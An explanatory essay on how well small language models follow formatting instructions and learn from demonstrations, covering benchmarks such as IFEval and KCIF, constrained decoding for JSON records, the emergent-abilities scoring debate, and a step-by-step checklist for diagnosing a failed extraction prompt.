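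Some of these gains may come from training on the kinds of requirements the tests contain. A program can check whether a reply is valid JSON or has fewer than 100 words, so developers can automatically reward a model for meeting these requirements. Aigazine reports that Liquid AI used further reinforcement learning to raise its 2.6B model's IFEval score from 81.3 to 88.1 and its IFBench score from 24.7 to 44.4. The model did improve at following checkable instructions, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds.

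Small models seem to have improved more generally. Nanbeige, a Chinese developer, reports that its 3B model beats Qwen3 32B on MultiChallenge, which tests how well models follow instructions spread over a conversation. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Qwen3.5 9B and 4B above all other models under 10B on its general index.

Size still predicts these scores when models differ enough in size. *IFMTBench* (2026) ran 15 models on IFEval and on its own test, which adds requirements to translation requests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, largely because the smallest models came last on both tests and the largest came first. Among the top eight models, the correlation fell to 0.65. Tencent's 7B translation model Hy-MT2 ranked fifth on IFEval but second among the open models on the translation test. Size and IFEval score are therefore unreliable ways to choose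 between two good models.

Scores in English can also overstate performance in other languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested instructions in 14 Indian languages and found a persistent gap between them and English, which larger models and written-out reasoning reduced. Models generally kept to structural requirements, which is fairly encouraging for JSON, but had trouble with exact wording, such as including a given keyword.

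### When the answer also has to be right

IFEval checks the form of a reply and mostly ignores whether it is correct. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested both at once in *KCIF*. They first had each model answer multiple-choice questions from five existing tests with the letter of the right option. Then they changed the instruction, for example to print the text of the right option in capitals, print it backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the wrong options. The prompts had no demonstrations, and the models could reason before answering. A reply counted only if it matched the expected answer exactly after software removed stray spaces and quotation marks.

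The table shows accuracy with the letter and average accuracy after the instruction changed. The last column is the difference as a share of accuracy with the letter.

| Model | Letter of the right option | With a changed instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 48% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 51% | 37% |
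| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 19% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 38% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 52% | 36% |

The 72B Qwen model follows the instructions better than the 7B one, even though all four Qwen models lose about 30 percentage points. If the instructions were equally hard for both, the 72B model would lose more points because it starts 26 points higher, but it loses no more than the 7B model.

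Size predicted the result well within each family but less well between families, since Gemma 2 27B lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama 3.1 70B. Models of every size lost accuracy, even when the instruction didn't apply, such as "if the answer is a number, write it in words" when the answer was not a number. These models date from 2024, and some of the instructions, such as writing text backwards, are awkward for any model that reads tokens instead of letters.

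Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can't Follow*, ran a broader but shallower test, sending 20 prompts to 256 models on a single day in October 2025. They used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Each prompt had one correct output. One prompt gave seven words and asked for those without repeated letters, in alphabetical order, as a JSON array. The models passed 43.7% of the tests overall. They did worst on changing strings of letters (12.0%) and better on converting formats (57.8%).

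Young and colleagues conclude that a model's size does not consistently predict how well it follows instructions, but they give no breakdown by size, and their list of top models offers only slight evidence. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B both passed 85% of the tests, but the 20B model got that result on a free service and passed only 75% on a paid one, a difference of two answers out of 20. The paper also gives two pass rates for the word-list test, 5.5% and 14.8%, and the software stopped waiting after ten seconds, which may have penalised models that reason at length. The study is good evidence that many models available in 2025 were unreliable with exact formats, but it does little to explain why.

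A third test, *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026), used demonstrations. It had 71 models read numbers in Arabic text, including dates, prices and addresses. In one version of the prompt, each of the three demonstrations included reasoning. The software counted a reply as structured if it could find the answer after a marker, such as the Arabic for "the final answer". Given the same demonstrations, six models gave structured replies at least 90% of the time, and 44 did so less than 10% of the time.

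The six were Qwen3 Max, Llama 3.1 405B, Command A, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen3 235B. None is a small open model, which fits the view that size helps. But large models failed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 99% of the numbers correctly with its best prompt but left the marker out of 93% of its replies. Alhumud and colleagues don't break the results down by size. They conclude that no prompt can turn a weak instruction-follower into a strong one. Four prompts are limited evidence for that, since changing a single separator can change a model's score considerably.

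"Structured" is a looser requirement here than in the office example. A reply without the marker often still contained the right number, and the software found it by taking the last number in the text. A program that expects a JSON record has no such fallback.

Strict answer-checking software can miss nearly all of a small model's correct answers. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025), people marked 100 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to easy science questions and accepted 93. A program that looked for the answer in a fixed pattern accepted 3. For the 1.7B model SmolLM2, people accepted 75 and the program accepted 8. On grade-school maths problems, the same kind of program agreed closely with the people for Llama (84 and 81), so the size of the error depends on the task and the pattern.

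### Blocking every token that breaks the format

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for a model to write its answer in the wrong form, because the software that runs the model intervenes before each token.

1. A developer describes the record in a schema, which lists its fields and the type of each value. In the office example, the name is text, the age is a whole number and the city is text.
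2. The software converts the schema into rules for what may come next at each point in the record.
3. The model reads the prompt and the output so far and gives a probability to every token it knows, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid record could continue that way. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and goes back to step 3. Once the record is complete, it allows only the token that ends the output.

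The table shows simplified rules for Omar Haddad's record.

| Output so far | Allowed next | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` | A greeting, `Omar`, a line break |
| `{"name": "` | Text, or a quotation mark to end the name | A line break |
| `{"name": "Omar Haddad", "age": ` | A digit | A quotation mark, `forty` |
| `{"name": "Omar Haddad", "age": 45` | Another digit, or a comma | A letter, a closing brace |
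| The whole record | The end of the output | Anything else, including a fifth person |

Suppose an instruction-tuned model is likely to begin with a friendly sentence, with probabilities of 70% for "Sure", 24% for "Omar" and 6% for the opening brace. The software blocks the first two because they can't start a JSON object, so the brace rises to 100% and the record starts correctly. At the age field, the model gives 50% to 28, which is Mei Tan's age, 40% to 45 and 10% to a quotation mark. The software blocks the quotation mark because the age must be a number, which raises 28 to 56% and 45 to 44%. It then picks 28, and the record is valid JSON with the wrong age.

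Constrained decoding therefore removes three of the five failures described earlier. The model can't reply with a sentence, return the input line or run on into invented people. It can still copy Mei Tan's record or put a wrong value in the right field, the two errors that a program won't detect. It can also echo the input inside a field, because `"name": "Omar Haddad, 45, Tunis"` is valid. If the output reaches its length limit before the closing brace, the record won't load.

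A developer can prevent some of the wrong values by tightening the rules. If the software builds new rules for each line and allows only text from that line, Mei Tan's name can't appear in Omar Haddad's record. This doesn't help with the harder version of the task, because the right value there, 50 (45 plus the number of letters in "Tunis"), isn't in the line.

Researchers disagree about whether the constraint makes a model reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Zhi Rui Tam and others compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON. The format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter restrictions generally lowered it further, but JSON helped on some classification tasks. Part of the loss occurred because, on one task, GPT-3.5 always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it had to answer before working anything out.

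The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison had used worse prompts for the structured answers. It reran three of the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct and got slightly higher scores with constrained decoding on all three. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its objection about the prompts is reasonable. The field-order problem is also easy to fix. In the harder office task, the schema could begin with a field for the working, so the model writes `"45 + 5 = 50"` before it fills in the age.

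A larger comparison from 2025, JSONSchemaBench, also favours constrained decoding. Saibo Geng and others collected about 10,000 schemas from real use and tested six systems. The best system supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. On reasoning tasks, constrained decoding raised accuracy by up to 4%. A small, flat record like the office one is easy for any of these systems, and the evidence suggests that enforcing its format does little harm if the model has room to reason first.

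### What demonstrations still add

If software can guarantee an output's format, demonstrations only need to improve its content. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) measured how much demonstrations do so in 7B models. The models sorted short texts, such as questions from bank customers, into as many as 151 categories. The researchers used a simple form of constrained decoding, adding a large constant to the score of every token that could lead to a valid category name, so a model could still choose the wrong category but could not invent one.

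The number of demonstrations ranged from one to about 2,000. The upper end is far beyond ordinary few-shot prompting and was possible because the newer models accept much longer prompts. The table shows each model's best accuracy with randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Model | 77 kinds of banking question | 151 kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (room for 100 to 145 demonstrations) | 56.4% | 60.9% |
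| Llama 2 7B, adapted to prompts of 80,000 tokens | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 86.8% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 93.2% |

Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by up to 50.8 points. The adapted Llama 2 7B gained an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Some earlier work had found that 7B models stop improving after a few demonstrations, but Bertsch and colleagues conclude that this is not an inherent limit of models that size. Without constrained decoding, the Llama 2 models were less accurate, especially when there were many categories, but they still improved with more demonstrations.

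The models seem to gain mainly by finding a similar demonstration and reusing its label. With one demonstration, choosing a banking question that shared words with the new one raised accuracy by 51.5 points over choosing at random. With 1,500 demonstrations, the difference was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random set that large nearly always contains a close match. Accuracy also hardly changed when Bertsch and colleagues stopped the model from comparing most of the demonstrations with one another, as long as it could still attend to all of them when it answered. These results show that 7B models can copy from the right example, but not that they can work out a new rule from a thousand examples.

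The models were also less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations when given more of them, and reordering 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as reordering 10. However, grouping the demonstrations by label lowered one model's score by 25.7 points on the 151-category task, with 1,169 demonstrations in the prompt.

Much larger models also need demonstrations to get the form of their output right. Without constrained decoding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B produced category names that didn't exist. They did this less often with more demonstrations, even after their accuracy had stopped improving.

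Demonstrations may add nothing on familiar tasks. Srivastava and colleagues tested 72 small models, which they define as having up to about 30 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems with five kinds of prompt. Two had no demonstrations, though one of these asked the model to reason step by step. The other three included five or eight worked examples. A plain question did as well as the longer prompts or better. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that too many instructions confuse small models, and that recent training has already taught the models to reason through such problems. The second explanation seems more likely, since the examples would then be redundant.

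The Arabic number test gave the opposite result because the models could not guess what kind of answer the test required. Across the 71 models, average accuracy was 28.8% with no demonstrations and 74.5% with three. Llama 3.1 405B got nothing right with no demonstrations, 48.1% with three, and 98.1% when the three included reasoning. A model also can't know an office's field names in advance, so a few demonstrations, or a schema that lists the fields, should still help a small model with Omar Haddad's record.

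## What does a failed prompt show about a model?

Suppose a 7B model gets almost none of the office records right and a 70B model gets most of them. To conclude from this that learning from examples appears somewhere between those two sizes, we need a score that reflects how close each model came, and models that differ in little besides size. Many reports of failure meet neither condition.

### How exact match can make steady progress look sudden

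Exact match gives a record one point if the whole string is right and zero otherwise. Suppose Omar Haddad's record is 30 tokens long and the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, regardless of what it wrote before. Its chance of getting the whole record right is then p^30.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per record, on average | Perfect records |
|---|---|---|
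| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, to about a third of its previous value at each of the last two steps. A tester who saw only the last column would report that the ability appears between the second row and the third. A model that gets 80% of its tokens right, as in the first row, produces a perfect record about once in 800 attempts. On a test of 50 records it would almost certainly score zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense.

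Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many reported emergent abilities arise this way. They start from the observation that a model's prediction error, or loss, tends to fall smoothly as the model grows:

```
loss per token = (N / c)^α
chance that a token is right = e^(−loss)
chance that all L tokens are right ≈ (chance that a token is right)^L
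```

*N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are constants, with *α* below zero. The losses in the last three rows of the table are about 0.105, 0.030 and 0.010. If a tenfold increase in size cuts the loss to about a third, those rows could be models with 1B, 10B and 100B parameters from one family, with no abrupt change at 10B.

In practice, errors on different tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. An instruction-tuned model that opens with "Sure" gets the record wrong at the first token, while a model that has written everything else correctly will rarely miss the closing brace. The formula shows how a jump can arise, but it isn't a reliable way to work out a model's token accuracy from its exact-match score.

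To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models two demonstrations and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. The models had 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. Under exact match, accuracy jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement became smooth. With only four sizes, and none between 6.7B and 175B, it is hard to tell a smooth curve from a jump. But when the researchers generated more test problems, even the small models, whose accuracy had appeared to be zero, scored above chance under exact match.

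Their second analysis covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had listed there appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. That share is weak evidence by itself, since it would also be high if most tasks used those scores. Rescoring gave better evidence. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

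Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. Small image-recognition networks get gradually better at reading handwritten digits as they grow, but an abrupt new "ability" appeared when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a set correctly. They did the same with transformers trained on Omniglot, the set of handwritten characters that Chan and colleagues had used to study in-context learning.

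Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities come from the choice of score, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. Exact match is still a reasonable score for the office. Its software can't load a record with one wrong bracket, so the difference between 4% and 40% matters. But an exact-match score of 4% doesn't show that the model had learned nothing.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

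Several researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the error on single examples and inside models during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the most detailed reply, redefining emergence in terms of loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved during training on 12 datasets. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other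 four, general exams and grade-school maths problems in each language, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring had caused the jump on the two exams. The probability of the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score (lower is better) improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not meaningful. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses the question, so the score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 before a model has learned anything about the subject. Du and colleagues suspect that the LaMDA results have the same flaw, and that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the tasks where the jump had seemed to disappear.

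This objection is strong for multiple-choice tests but weaker for the maths problems, which Du and colleagues scored by exact match and didn't rescore. The 2.2 figure also doesn't carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it.

A later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), helps to explain why smoother scores disagree. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each question's score followed the amount of computation used in training. On a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the options lowered the share to about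 40%, and using accuracy lowered it further. The Brier score did little to restore the correlation.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose it gives the right answer 40%. It will be right if it divides the remaining 60% equally among three wrong options, but wrong if it puts all 60% on one of them. Training tends to raise the probabilities of wrong options too, by amounts that vary greatly from question to question.

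The probability a 7B model assigns to Omar Haddad's record could therefore rise steadily with training while the probability of Mei Tan's record rose just as fast. A tester who tracked only Haddad's record would see smooth progress, but one who tracked which record the model preferred might see nothing and then a sudden change. Yang and colleagues' measure of copying avoids this problem because it compares the copied form with its main rival, the correct form.

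### What small models reveal about larger ones

If an ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, extrapolating from small models that fail won't predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models contain useful information anyway. They used copies of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, saved during training at 3B, 7B and 13B. On four benchmarks, the 3B models stayed at or near chance with few-shot prompts throughout training, while the 7B and 13B models rose above chance before the end. The jumps remained on the two benchmarks that the researchers rescored by the probability of the right answer, so scoring doesn't explain all of them.

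Fine-tuning the models on a benchmark, often with only a few hundred examples, moved the point at which scores rose above chance towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues described each curve as flat until the loss falls below a point *E* and rising in a straight line after that. They then fitted a formula for how *E* depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

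```
score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B
E = k × (log D)^a + C
```

*A*, *B*, *k*, *a* and *C* are numbers fitted to the data. Setting *D* to the number of demonstrations in an ordinary prompt predicts when few-shot prompting will start to work. Using only the 3B models, Snell and colleagues predicted that point to within 0.1 in loss on all four benchmarks. The method could predict ahead by about four times the training computation on MMLU and the maths problems, but only about twice on commonsense questions and judging grammar.

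For APPS, a much harder coding test, there is only a forecast. Llama 2 solved 0.04% of the problems at 7B and 13B parameters and 0.16% at 70B, and the fitted curve predicts improvement at about 325B, with a range of 250B to 500B. Nobody has trained a Llama 2 that large to check. Llama 2's developers reportedly did not choose its training text with code in mind, so the forecast applies to models trained on that text, not to coding in general.

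Two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training data, but on MMLU and commonsense questions, the second began to score above chance at a higher loss on a shared sample of web text. The loss at which a model family rises above chance therefore depends partly on its training data.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that models with equal loss had equal abilities across different sizes, designs and tokenizers, as long as the training text was fixed. It also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Together, these findings support comparing models by loss when the data is the same, and distrusting simple trends otherwise. The paper's own experiments show that small models are harder to train well: 7.9% of training settings came close to the best result at 4M parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134M.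 Some small models may therefore be weak only because their settings were poor, though this is probably a minor concern at 7B.

### When the test gets in the way

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers readily apply this distinction when a model succeeds, by asking whether it really has the ability, but rarely when it fails.

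One good example concerns nested grammar. In "The dogs that the girl who knows the teachers feeds are hungry", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", even though "girl" and "teachers" come between them. Yair Lakretz and others found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

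The models had the same weights in both tests, so the first result couldn't have shown that they lacked the grammar. This doesn't mean every small model would improve with examples, and in the dispute over 7B models the examples are part of what researchers are testing. But a prompt with three office records may give a model as little preparation as Lampinen's models had at first.

A model can also know something but fail when asked about it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing what a model knows. One gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" is more probable than "is". The other quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next. In tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar on three OpenAI models and three Flan-T5 models (80M to 3B parameters),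 measuring probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking, or better. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank obtained a similar result with pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". According to Millière and Rathkopf, comparing the two sentences' probabilities often gave better results than asking the model to reply 1 or 2, across model sizes. Hu and Frank conclude that the extra demands of a task can hide what smaller models are able to do (*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, 2024). Similarly, van Duijn and colleagues point out that, on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, a base model may be unable to answer in the required form but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

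A model can also fail to show an ability because it does too little computation. Jonas Geiping and others built a model that can repeat its internal calculation before choosing a word. In one test sentence, someone needs larger jars because something was too big to fit, and the model has to identify what was too big. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the right answer, "glow sticks". Ordinary models get a similar benefit from writing out their reasoning.

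A prompt may also fail because one process in the model interferes with another. Models trained on a kind of clock arithmetic can develop a general method but still make errors until further training removes the answers they memorised. Interference fits the copying errors that Ali and colleagues reduced by switching off neurons, but not Pythia's failures on made-up words. This explanation therefore needs evidence for each model and task.

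One could object that, with enough excuses, no failure would ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes. That is sometimes hard to decide, as in the dispute over letter puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern in a scrambled alphabet. Some researchers took poor scores as a sign that the models can't reason by analogy, while others blamed the counting that the puzzles require.

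The harder office task has the same problem, because its rule depends on the length of the city's name. A model that reads "Tunis" as one or two tokens might work out the rule and still miscount the letters. If the model succeeded when the rule was changed to "age plus ten", which requires no letter counting, its earlier failure would be weak evidence about its ability to learn rules from examples.

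### Models that disappear from the results

Researchers often leave out models that give no usable answers. Because Lee and Lim did this in H-TEST, their explanation that these models lacked in-context learning went untested. The models also differ in data, tuning and size, so even if the explanation is right for all of them, it can't show that size was the cause.

Leaving out only the unusable replies causes a different distortion. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions in the right form and gets 45 right, while model B answers all 100 in the right form and gets 70 right. If the tester counts only usable replies, A scores 75% and B scores 70%. If unusable replies count as wrong, A scores 45% and B still scores 70%. Neither of A's scores shows how many of the other 40 questions it could have answered. Reporting the share of usable replies separately from the accuracy among them, as Wysocka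 and colleagues did, lets a reader see whether the model failed to follow the answer format or failed at the task.

Publishing the outputs would help more. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's arithmetic because they could query the models, but they couldn't rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which their developers kept private. Open 7B models are easier to check because anyone can rerun them and read their probabilities.

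### Checking the office prompt

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up when researchers change the score, the subset of the test and the prompt, and look for a mechanism. A claim that an ability is missing should be tested the same way. When a model fails on Omar Haddad's record, the easiest checks come first.

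1. Check the set-up. Print the exact text that reaches the model and the exact text that comes back, confirm whether the weights are the base or the instruction-tuned version, and run the same prompt in a second program. If the right record appears, the fault was in the software or the template and the first result is no evidence about the model.

2. Read the raw output for at least 50 different people, not just Omar. A right record followed by invented ones means the model did the task and needs a stop sequence. A sentence with the right values means it understood the request but not the form. Mei Tan's record, returned again and again, points to copying. Score the name, age and city separately as well as together, since a model that gets two fields right in every record has an exact-match score of zero.

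3. Compare probabilities. Give the model the record up to `"age": ` and look at what it expects next. If it gives 35% to a quotation mark, 30% to 45 and 25% to 28, it will write the wrong form but it prefers Omar's age to Mei Tan's, and constrained decoding will probably fix the record. If 28 is ahead of 45, the wrong value is winning and enforcing the format won't help. Compare records that differ in one field, because a longer record has a lower probability for its length alone.

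4. Test plain copying. Show a random string twice, stop halfway through the second copy and let the model finish. Pythia models of 410M parameters can repeat short random sequences, so a 7B model that can't do it probably has a fault in the set-up or a mismatch in how the tokenizer splits the string. If it can, ask it to find one person's city in a list. Failure there, after success with the string, suggests trouble with choosing the right line.

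5. Change the labels. Replace "name", "age" and "city" with invented words, then put the city under "name". A model that manages only the usual field names has recognised a familiar kind of record. One that manages the invented names is using the demonstrations to learn which value goes where. Swapped names are harder, and a failure on those alone is weak evidence, since larger models fail that kind of test too. To test a new rule, start with "age plus ten".

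6. Vary the examples. Change their order, the people in them, their number and the separator, and record the spread of scores as well as the average. If accuracy ranges from 10% to 90%, the first prompt was a poor one. If it stays near zero with the same kind of error across ten or twenty reasonable prompts, the evidence against the model is much stronger, though it still concerns this model and this task.

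7. Fine-tune briefly. Use a few hundred prompts, each with its own small rule, and keep the rule for the final test out of them. If the model then follows the new rule from demonstrations, a model of its size can learn the procedure and its original training hadn't taught it. If it handles only the rules it practised, it has learned those rules and not how to learn from a prompt. Improvement may come partly from trivial habits, such as guessing the commonest answer, so compare the result with a model that always gives that answer. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability that is already there or speeds up its arrival, so success at this step doesn't prove that the original model had it. A failure is also ambiguous, because more examples or better settings might have worked.

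8. Compare sizes within one family trained on the same data, such as Pythia, using the same set of prompts for every model. If only the larger models succeed, size helped under that training. Then compare a large model from early in training with a smaller one from later, chosen so that their losses match. If they do equally well, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, the small model was held back by how well it predicts text, and more or better training might make up the difference. If the larger model still does better at the same loss, that is evidence for an effect of size itself. Either result holds for that family's training text, and Pythia's 300 billion tokens are few by the standards of 2026.
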